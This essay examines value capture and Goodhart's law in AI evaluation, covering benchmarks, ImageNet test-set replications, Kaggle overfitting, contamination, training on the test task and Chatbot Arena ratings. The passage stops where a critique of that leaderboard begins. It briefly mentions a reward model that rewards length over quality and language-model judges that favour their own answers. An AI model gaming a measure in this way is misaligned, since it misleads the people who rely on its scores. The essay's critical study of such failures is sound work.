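# Value capture by AI evaluation metrics, and whether expert review, written reports or multiple metrics reduce it

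## Value capture, Goodhart's law and the three remedies

Value capture happens when people let a simplified measure of something they care about determine decisions that it should only inform. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, discusses it mostly through everyday cases such as step counters, citation counts and law school rankings. AI has many similar measures. Researchers, companies, customers and governments compare AI systems by test scores, rankings built from users' votes and tests of whether a system has crossed a danger threshold, and they use the results to decide what to build, buy and release. Critics of this practice usually propose some mixture of expert review, written reports and more metrics. These remedies may reduce a score's influence on decisions, or they may only replace it with a new score that has the same influence. Distinguishing these outcomes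 requires a few concepts.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might consist of a thousand exam questions with known answers, scored by the percentage that a system gets right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. Benchmarks and leaderboards let research groups that have never met compare their work and easily repeat the comparison whenever a new system comes out.

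A benchmark score is meant to represent something wider than performance on its particular questions, such as medical knowledge or programming skill. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Social Data*, a review of methods for research on data from online platforms, points out that metrics often stand in for things no one can observe directly, and that two metrics of the same thing, such as user satisfaction, can disagree. A benchmark can also lose validity after publication. If its questions or answers enter a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memorization rather than ability.

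### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting another quantity that had kept a stable relationship with it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart generalized this in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A policy that relies on such a regularity can change those institutions.

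Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities, gives the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's version is less blunt because it describes only a tendency, so some measures may remain good after they become targets.

Thomas and Uminsky see a particular difficulty for AI, because training a neural network means adjusting it to improve a numerical measure. The measure is therefore a target from the start. Developers then use further scores to choose among the trained models, and customers use still others to choose among the developers' products.

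Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. The basketball illustrations below come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

- Regressional: choosing by the score also means choosing for the error in it, so a scout who recruits by height alone will miss a better player who is shorter.
- Extremal: a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at the extremes; the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
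- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that leaves the goal untouched, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own learn which measure counts and manipulate it, like players who lie about their height.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal variant with an example closer to AI. A reward model, which scores another model's answers, may come to give long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by these scores then yields longer answers of no better quality. Contamination fits the causal variant if it is accidental, and the adversarial variant if a developer deliberately trains on the test. Garrabrant considers the regressional variant by far the most benign but also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the score and the goal differ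 at all. He considers the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation.

### A worked example

Let V be the value that people care about, say a system's real usefulness, and let E be everything else that moves its score: lucky questions, a familiar format, training aimed at the test. The score is V + E. Suppose that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, so that zero stands for an average system. The best estimate of V for a system with score s is then

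expected V = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads. The fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences in value.

With both variances equal to 1, the fraction is 1/2, so a score of 2 predicts a value of 1. Half of the system's apparent lead is error, although nobody has cheated. This is the regressional variant on its own. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, says this variant seems the easiest to beat because one can "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking each score by the right fraction.

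Suppose developers now put effort into raising the score alone. Some try harder than others, and outsiders cannot tell which, so the variance of E increases. If all of them gained the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same and a reader who knew the amount could subtract it. When Var(E) rises from 1 to 4, the fraction falls from 1/2 to 1/5. A score of 2 then predicts a value of 0.4 instead of 1, and a system needs a score of 5 for the estimate to be 1. Anyone who still multiplies the score by 1/2 will overestimate the system's value by a factor of 2.5. The Bayesian correction helps only readers who know the current variance of E, and a single score contains no information about that variance.

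The bell curve makes this a mild case. However large Var(E) grows, a higher score still predicts a higher V, so the system with the top score still has the highest expected V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that much depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. When the discrepancy has long tails, so that very large errors are more common, it is more likely that further pressure on the measure may become useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harm it (the strong form). A benchmark with a rare exploit worth an enormous number of points is probably closer to this long-tailed case than to the bell curve.

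### Nguyen's account of capture

Nguyen is concerned with what happens to people's values when they read scores. He sets three conditions for value capture. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit expression of one of those values, usually in simplified or numerical form. Third, they adopt that expression unmodified, and it comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that area.

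Nguyen opens with a couple, John and Shelley, who planned their European holiday around the step counts on their Fitbits (wristbands that count steps). They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because they had no equally clear measure of the other two.

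Nguyen's main evidence is *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before US News and World Report began to rank the schools, applicants read about a school's mission, visited it, and talked to people there. Afterwards, most of them chose mainly by rank. Schools with a distinctive mission, such as serving a poor local community, fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants, and most of them gave up the mission. Nguyen counts only the applicants as a clear example of value capture, because most of them seemed to care about the rank itself. The administrators faced perverse incentives and may have kept their own values. Espeland and Sauder drew on online discussions among applicants, where the people most taken with rankings may also post the most, so the study may overstate how many applicants cared about rank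 itself. The distinction between value capture and perverse incentives still holds, and it matters for AI companies, which have commercial reasons to chase a score whether or not they believe in it.

Value capture can also happen to groups. Members of a university department may agree that they care most about curiosity and still make daily decisions by whatever clear metric is available. Governments have competed over their rank in the UN's Human Development Index, although its makers called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Companies, research communities and public agencies do most AI evaluation, so much of the analysis of the cases below depends on value capture applying to groups.

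In what Nguyen calls wholesale capture, people come to describe their values differently: someone who entered a career for joy now talks only of money. In application capture, the description stays the same, but a metric determines how the values are applied. An academic still says, sincerely, that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges each of her papers by its citations and writes the next one to resemble those that did well. Mission statements are therefore poor evidence of whether capture has occurred, since a laboratory whose staff all say they want useful and safe systems may still use a benchmark to choose which ones to release.

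People can use a metric without being captured by it. Nguyen imagines wearing a Fitbit because he wants to feel less stiff and clumsy. He aims at the step count each day, and after a few months he asks whether he does feel better. If he doesn't, he drops the device or adds other goals. This is controlled proxy use, because he still judges the metric by the fuller value. From outside, controlled use and application capture look the same as long as the metric works. They differ when the metric and the fuller value conflict, so the best evidence of control is an occasion when people overrode, changed or abandoned the metric. Nguyen adds, from his own observation, that many cases of capture begin as innocent proxies.

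### Portability, and the reply to "just pick better metrics"

Nguyen's explanation of why an institution's metrics make poor personal values rests on Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a history of quantification. Porter argues that qualitative knowledge is nuanced and sensitive to context, but hard to use in bulk or pass to people who lack the background. Quantification strips out most of the context, so people without the background can read, add up and compare what is left.

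Porter uses the example of the hide, the amount of land that would support an average family in England. Only a local could judge a hide, because it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil and also depended on weather and game. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a clerk in a distant capital can manage acres without having seen them. Acres replaced hides when administration was centralized, although the hide carried more information about what people wanted land for. Grades have a similar history. They can't address what one student was trying to do in one essay, as written comments can, but an admissions officer can quickly sort a thousand applicants by them. A purchasing office can likewise use a laboratory's benchmark scores without knowing the details behind them.

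Nguyen argues that choosing better metrics would not solve the problem of value capture. An institution needs a metric that is narrow, standardised and rigid, because people in many different places have to apply it in the same way. These properties make it a bad fit as the value of a person or a small group, and a replacement metric will have them too. In *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he describes meeting machine-learning researchers who were building a system to make good art and had defined "good art" by hours of engagement on Netflix. When he objected, they said they would use a better definition if he could show them a large dataset with one. He thinks it very unlikely that such a dataset will ever exist.

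The argument shows that no portable metric captures everything, but some metrics are still better than others. A benchmark with sound questions is clearly better than one full of faulty ones, and Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* offers practical design advice. The argument also applies more strongly to whether an answer is helpful, which varies a great deal from one office to the next, than to whether a program runs, which varies little.

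Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, which gives up a close fit for efficiency. He thinks this trade is worth making when many people must work together towards one precise goal, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, but a poor one in fitness, music or family life. He proposes a "value federalism" in which people set some values at the largest scale, some in smaller communities and some alone. His January 2026 book, *The Score*, presents the wider argument about scoring systems to general readers.

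The idea needs two adjustments to fit AI. First, Nguyen objects to capture mainly because off-the-rack values serve the captured person's own flourishing badly. When a company releases a model because of a narrow score, however, much of the loss falls on other people, who never chose the metric. Second, the federal picture supports shared standards for some AI decisions and local judgement for others. A shared threshold for dangerous capabilities looks like the vaccination case, since rival companies and governments must agree on what counts as crossing it. A clinic choosing software for its own patients looks more like a case for local judgement.

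### Where capture and Goodhart's law come apart

Writers on metrics often treat value capture as another name for Goodhart's law. Either can occur without the other.

A benchmark can fail in the way Goodhart's law predicts without causing value capture. Suppose that developers have trained their models on a benchmark's questions and that everybody in the field knows it. The score no longer tracks ability, but buyers ignore it, researchers leave it out of their papers, and nobody uses it to make decisions.

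Suppose instead that a test accurately measures one skill, such as solving mathematics problems, and stays accurate however hard developers try to raise their scores. A laboratory that uses this test begins its meetings with the latest result. After a year or so, no one there asks any longer whether the model admits what it does not know, or whether a student could learn from its solutions. The score is still accurate, but the laboratory has lost the habit of asking about anything the test does not measure. Likewise, John and Shelley's wristbands may have counted every step correctly.

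Fresh, secret questions would repair the first benchmark but would not help the second laboratory. They might even make its problem worse, because people defer more readily to a score they have reason to trust. Nguyen writes in Issues in Science and Technology that he worries about more than bad actors who game a metric, because well-meaning policymakers who want to be objective can overlook a large part of the world even when nobody is dishonest. The two problems also make each other worse. A captured organisation puts more effort into the score alone, which is what raised the variance of E in the worked example, and it has fewer people looking at the evidence that would reveal the change.

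### The remedies of Thomas and Uminsky

Thomas and Uminsky collect cases in which a metric went wrong. One is from England in the 2000s, where some hospitals responded to targets for emergency waiting times by keeping patients waiting in ambulances and reclassifying stretchers in hallways as beds. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. Thomas and Uminsky would still use metrics, but they recommend using several together, adding qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected.

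The case for using several metrics is that they give a fuller picture and are harder to game all at once. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. They report no result of the change. The V + E example shows when a second metric should help. Suppose a system scores 2 on two measures of the same V, each with an error of variance 1. If the errors are independent, the two scores together predict a value of about 1.33, compared with 1 from one score alone. If the same test-directed effort has inflated both scores equally, so that the errors are identical, the prediction stays at 1. Ten benchmarks that share a format and are open to the same trick may therefore be little more informative than one.

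Someone also has to choose which metrics go in the slate. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on assessments of the impact of AI systems, argues that including every possible metric of, for example, fairness does not avoid the problem of selection, and that justifying a choice takes conceptual work. Thomas and Uminsky warn against reducing a slate to a single score. A composite index does this by computing one number from many benchmark scores, which gives people a single target again.

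Qualitative accounts can cover what metrics miss, since nobody can foresee everything users will run into and pick all the right metrics in advance. Thomas and Uminsky point to model cards, documents in which developers set out a model's intended uses, assumptions and caveats beside its test results. AI companies now publish longer documents of this kind, including system cards, risk reports and safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Narrative reports can express doubts that a score cannot, but people may not read them, as happened with the long report behind the Human Development Index. Nguyen describes a similar problem at his own university, where the grading database stores his comments on students, but the comments cannot be added up across students, and little sign of them remains by the time figures reach the people who decide. He also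 grants that narrative lets in personal bias, and that relying on trusted local experts can let in corruption.

Involving those affected means involving both domain experts and the people on whom a system will have most impact. Thomas and Uminsky want both groups to help design the metrics from the beginning. The form of involvement that AI developers use most readily is expert review, in which people with knowledge of a field examine a system's outputs directly before anyone reduces them to a score. Involvement can be a mere formality. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, summarises a talk by Rachel Thomas that included a complaint about organisers who only wanted to be able to say they had consulted Indigenous people.

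Sincere participation also has a limit, which Nguyen calls value swamping. In his lightly fictionalised example, humanities staff at his university met to set their own goals. They settled on more posts and a more racially diverse faculty, but dropped creativity and diversity of intellectual interests because no one could track them over the years. Although no outsider had imposed the targets, the size of the group was enough to exclude what it could not count.

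Thomas and Uminsky thus have much stronger evidence for the problem than for their remedies. They cite figures and investigations to document the failures, but for the remedies they offer arguments and examples of organisations that adopted them.

### Reduction and relocation

None of these works supplies a way to decide whether a remedy has succeeded. The cases that follow use a working test, put together for the purpose. A remedy reduces value capture if it meets three conditions:

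1. It exposes something that the score missed.
2. What it exposes changes decisions.
3. It goes on doing both after people know that it counts.

It relocates capture if its own output becomes the new target and people no longer check that output against the fuller value.

The first condition concerns construct validity and is usually the easiest to document. Experts read a sample of a model's answers and find errors that the benchmark had marked correct. The second condition follows from Nguyen's definition, in which capture depends on what dominates a decision. If people praise an expert finding but don't act on it, the old score still dominates the decision, and the remedy has neither reduced capture nor relocated it. Good evidence for the second condition is a specific release, purchase or claim that someone withdrew or changed because of the finding, though even then the decision might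 have gone the same way for other reasons.

Goodhart's law is the reason for the third condition, which most remedies have had the least time to meet. When a panel of doctors first reviews a model's answers, nobody has shaped those answers to please them. If their judgements then become a rubric, a list of written criteria with points, and developers train against it, a high mark may come to reflect the habits that earn points. The developers can then lose sight again of whether the answers would serve a patient well. But a new score does not by itself mean that value capture has relocated to it. Developers keep the proxy under control if they still bring doctors back to read answers without the rubric, and revise or abandon it when the doctors' readings disagree with the points.

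## ImageNet and Kaggle: rankings that held after becoming targets

The best evidence against alarm about Goodhart's law comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed throughout the 2010s. It consists of photographs from Flickr sorted into 1,000 classes, including breeds of dog. Developers train a program on one part of the collection and have it label photographs from another part. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of photographs for which the program's first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the right class is among its top five guesses. These scores were a proxy for what researchers valued, which was the ability to recognise things in photographs that nobody had collected yet.

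A test score fairly estimates a program's ability only if the test played no part in designing the program. For years, researchers commonly broke this rule by trying out settings on ImageNet's public test images and keeping whatever raised the score. This can cause adaptive overfitting, in which repeated use of one test produces programs that suit its particular items and do worse on others.

Luck alone can raise the top score on a test, especially a small one. Suppose that 1,000 programs all have a true accuracy of 75% and make their mistakes independently. The luckiest will score about 76.4% on a test of 10,000 images and about 88% on a test of 100. A developer who then builds on the lucky programs and tests again can raise the score further without making the programs any more accurate.

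### The rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet they went back to Flickr and took photographs from about the same period as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the photographs that showed a given class, with instructions close to the original ones. They then ran a decade's worth of existing models on 10,000 of the new images. Five of the results give the pattern:

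| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

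To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts. Written in terms of accuracy, the split is

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score)

where A is the model's accuracy over the whole supply of images from which the old test came, and A′ is its accuracy over the supply behind the new test. The difference between the old score and A measures adaptive overfitting. A − A′ measures how much harder the new supply is. The remainder is sampling luck, which 10,000 images keep to about one point either way, so it can't explain a fall of 11.

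Comparing many models can help separate overfitting from harder images, which is impossible with one model's results. Later models' lead over earlier ones grew on the new test, whereas it should have shrunk if they had climbed the ranking by fitting the old test. On ImageNet the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a lead of 10 points became a lead of about 11. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69.

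Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to the images. They assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how often workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in one version and 2.1 points above it in another, although every image had a correct label. An accuracy of 83% depended heavily on how people had chosen the photographs. Years of adaptation to the original test might still have lowered every model's accuracy on new images by about the same number of points, which would be a form of overfitting. Detecting that would take a second test set drawn at random from the same images as the first.

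### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has many such pairs. It randomly divides each test set into a public part and a private part, and contestants submit answers for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. The public leaderboard shows scores on the public part throughout the competition, but scores on the private part decide the winner. Because the division is random, a gap between a program's two scores comes mostly from overfitting or chance.

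Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores across 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little sign of substantial overfitting, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps between the two scores were sometimes wider, but usually below one percentage point. Most of the large gaps in accuracy came from competitions with very small test sets. One public test set held only 90 examples, and another competition drew its roughly 4,000 examples from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

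Their most sensitive statistical test found statistically significant gaps more often than chance would produce, although on a big test set even a tiny gap can be significant. Some mild overfitting probably occurred. They measured gaps in scores rather than changes in rank, because nearly tied contestants swap places by luck. Kaggle is therefore weaker evidence about rankings than ImageNet is. Individual contestants can overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its program semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, though the winner's lead was solid.

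Kaggle contestants also know that the private score will decide the prize, which gives them a reason to distrust the public score. ImageNet researchers faced no later hidden test, so they had a stronger incentive to overfit.

### Why the order could hold

Ranking contestants requires very little of the information in their scores. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) bases an algorithm for running leaderboards on this fact. According to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), the algorithm publishes a contestant's new score only when it beats their previous best by a statistically significant margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If a leaderboard publishes every score in full, a contestant can exploit it by submitting many variants and combining the ones that happened to do well.

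Suppose a field takes notice only of gains of at least one percentage point. Accuracy can then rise from 55% to 85% in at most 30 steps, however many thousands of programs people try. Researchers learn only that the other programs failed, so they don't learn enough about individual test images to fit them closely. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers are in effect already following the Ladder algorithm if they use a test only to see whether their latest program clearly beats the previous best.

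Recht and colleagues' second explanation is that the competing models were too similar for overfitting to separate them. Developers trained them on the same fixed set of images by similar methods, and the models shared many errors. A quirk of the test then affects all their scores alike, as in the V + E example when every system gains the same number of points and the ranking stays the same. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring either explanation.

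The number of classes may also have helped the rankings hold. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of tuning a program's settings against a test, cites theoretical results that overfitting is harder when there are many classes. The study found some overfitting from tuning in about 40% of runs, and the neural networks it tested were among the more prone to it.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

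Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, published a book on benchmarks in 2026. Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), reports that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Before the book came out, he made the argument more fully in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

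Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts nearly every criticism of them. They narrow research, invite gaming, carry social biases and depend on badly paid labellers, and he writes that "all of this is true", but he points out that they worked anyway. According to statistical theory, machine-learning researchers should have restricted access to the test set, but they put it on the internet, where millions of people downloaded it.

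Hardt's explanation is that model rankings replicate across datasets, although scores don't. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and their ImageNet order agrees well with their order on many other datasets. Hardt's group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but is otherwise as different as they could make it. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from Hardt's institute, they selected ImageNot's pictures from a noisy web crawl by their captions alone. When they trained the well-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. This goes further than the rebuilt test set because it suggests that ImageNet identified better designs for learning from pictures in general, although ImageNot still tests only sorting pictures into classes.

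Even if a benchmark's rankings are reliable, people often rely on its scores, which don't carry over from one dataset to another. Hardt mentions chief executives who tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

He says language models have changed three things. Outsiders no longer know what data a model was trained on, so they can't tell whether its score reflects ability or preparation. Developers now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order at the top. And as models become more capable than the people who judge them, developers turn to other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. When the judge is no better than the model under test, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

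### Unequal preparation in language models

Unequal preparation weakens the ImageNet defence more than the other changes do. ImageNet competitors normally trained on the same images, whereas language-model developers choose their own training text and can choose it to suit a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to do this. The method places benchmark questions and a sample of documents in a shared mathematical space, scores each document by its closeness to the questions, and trains a classifier to score the whole collection. The developer then keeps the highest-ranking documents.

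This is called training on the test task. The developer doesn't have to copy any test questions, and the model may well get better at that kind of question. But it also gains on models whose developers chose training text for other purposes, and its lead may not extend to similar tasks. Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a worse student who prepared for the exam and a better one who did not. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

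Recent results support the diagnosis. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work in which model rankings often varied substantially between related tasks, but agreed much better once all the models had received the same extra training examples. The paper replaces those examples with a form of reinforcement learning at test time and gets a similar result. Rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed for the models as released, but came much closer to agreeing after the reinforcement learning. Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it agreed both before and after.

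Giving models equal preparation before testing them restores stable rankings, but ordinary leaderboards don't do this. The resulting ranking shows which model would do best after that preparation, which is useful to a researcher comparing designs. A company that will use a model as released needs to know how well it already performs on the company's own work.

Contamination goes beyond this kind of preparation. The literature summary in *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that researchers have documented models taking in test data from popular benchmarks directly, that paraphrased questions slip past filters that look for matching text, and that datasets derived from a benchmark can carry its content indirectly. Developers can check for some of this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks,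 looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check covers only the training data available to whoever runs it, and outsiders usually have none. Contamination is a current problem in coding tests. *The Automated Understudy*, by Notes from the Circus, recounts that OpenAI found leading models could reproduce reference solutions or details of the questions.

Both explanations for ImageNet's stability look weaker here. The models no longer share a training set, so a quirk of the test may affect their scores differently. Developers also are not all trying to beat the same record. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) find in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that comparison has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to company posts and press releases, where developers highlight results on benchmarks they choose themselves. A developer who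 can choose the test after seeing the scores benefits far more from luck than one who must beat a common record.

### Whether the ranking is of the right thing

Critics of benchmarks can accept every replication so far and still object, because even a perfectly stable ranking may order models by something other than what people think it measures.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make this objection with a children's book in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold particular kinds of things, such as carrots, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that people make the same mistake when they present benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of progress towards general visual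 or language understanding. A benchmark is finite and specific, and expanding it does not make it a general measure. They don't deny that such benchmarks are useful. Their position paper relies on argument and examples, and does not estimate how often the mistake misleads anyone.

Emily Bender, one of its authors, described the resulting habit in the TechTalks article *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* (2021). She said people work to raise their results on a benchmark, then talk about those results in terms of the benchmark's general framing. This closely resembles application capture, because researchers still talk about understanding while the benchmark determines what they do.

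ImageNot is a partial answer to Raji and colleagues, since it shows that a ranking can hold well beyond the photographs it was based on. The rebuilt test set doesn't answer them, because Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could. That was right for detecting overfitting, but the new test would share any fault in the procedure. For example, TechTalks notes that ImageNet's objects usually sit in the centre of the picture, seen from a normal angle, and a second set of photographs composed the same way would confirm the same ranking.

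Kalaitzidis (2026) makes a more radical version of the objection in *The Evaluation Trap*. On this account, the target itself moves, whereas Goodhart's law assumes a stable target that the measure stops tracking. As a benchmark becomes the accepted sign of a capability, researchers build systems that do well on it and gradually redefine the capability as whatever those systems do. The goal shifts to fit the measure, so no gap between them shows up.

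Kalaitzidis proposes that designers state what a capability requires, then ask whether a system without that capability could still pass the test. The paper applies this method to a 2026 proposal for machines that learn on their own from interacting with the world. The proposal criticises current systems for learning almost nothing after release. However, its tests have fixed solutions and conventional performance measures, and Kalaitzidis argues that they could not distinguish such a machine from an ordinary one that reached the same results by other means.

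The argument depends on caring how a system gets its answers. Someone sorting holiday photographs has little reason to care, as long as the sorting also works on next year's photographs. Kalaitzidis accepts that the proposed method has failed if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions at least as well as criteria built by the method. Nobody has yet run that comparison, but rankings were replicated on ImageNot, which gives some reason to think that standard benchmarks would do better than Kalaitzidis expects, at least for images.

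The evidence of poor construct validity is more direct for language models. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) presents BetterBench, which drew up 46 best practices for benchmarks and found large differences in quality among the benchmarks in current use. She describes some that are documented too poorly for others to reproduce the results, some that can't separate a real difference from noise, and some whose questions are a poor measure of an abstract concept. Her example is GPQA, on which a score of 87% was used to support a claim of "graduate-level reasoning". GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects, and in her view they do not test reasoning. Even if they did, the score would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, because the test is far smaller than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

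### What ImageNet leaves open about capture

ImageNet is a clear counterexample to Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law. Researchers made its ranking a target for most of a decade, and it remained a good measure of which models classified images better. This is consistent with Goodhart's own wording, which describes a tendency, and it suggests that a large test, shared training data and a habit of counting only clear gains can limit that tendency. Under those conditions, making a better model was apparently easier than making one that only did well on the test.

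Value capture depends on what researchers did with the ranking, which the replication studies did not examine. Other evidence is mixed, though researchers do abandon some benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, an older image benchmark that researchers came to regard as solved once accuracy reached about 99.87%. But they dropped MNIST because it was too easy, whereas controlled proxy use, in Nguyen's sense, requires checking whether programs that do well on a metric fail the people who use them.

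Recht's own replication is the strongest evidence in ImageNet's favour, but he describes a field in which such checks have little place. In *Benchmarking Culture*, a post on his blog argmin, he writes that "machine learning as a discipline has no foundation beyond evaluation". He argues that an evaluation that has to be fair and readable to everyone must become numerical, and that once people have declared the number, everything turns into optimisation. This is close to Nguyen's account of why institutions need portable metrics. A new test set drawn by the old procedure can confirm the rankings, but deciding whether the field should have spent a decade on the benchmark takes evidence from outside it.

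## Chatbot Arena: a ranking by user votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public compare language models by voting on their answers. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in 2023. Visitors write the questions and judge the answers themselves, unlike in ImageNet, whose makers fixed the photographs and the right answers in advance.

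A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and receives two answers side by side, labelled A and B, from models the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's voters. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't simply reward a brand they like.

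*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) presented the site as a remedy for the weaknesses of fixed tests. Multiple-choice questions don't resemble the open-ended requests people make of a chatbot, fixed questions leak into training data, and many tasks have no agreed right answer. Visitors to the site bring new questions every day and know what they want from the answer. In conference slides, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The ranking was therefore meant to measure how well a model satisfies people using it for their own purposes. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes.

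### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang and colleagues instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating and predicts results from the gap between ratings. On the chess-style scale that the site publishes, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

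where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1526 points in the week ending 15 November 2026, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The tenth-placed model had 1497. With a gap of 29 points, voters choosing between these two models would prefer the leader 54% of the time. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a gap of 400 to 91%.

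The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This works only if visitors keep asking similar kinds of questions, because a model that wins on poetry may lose on programming. But the questions did change, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that the site retired before such a change keeps a rating based on the older questions, which can distort the ratings of models that were compared with it.

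### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The figures on visitors' languages come from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the main critique of the site. The researchers analysed about two million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its rivals.

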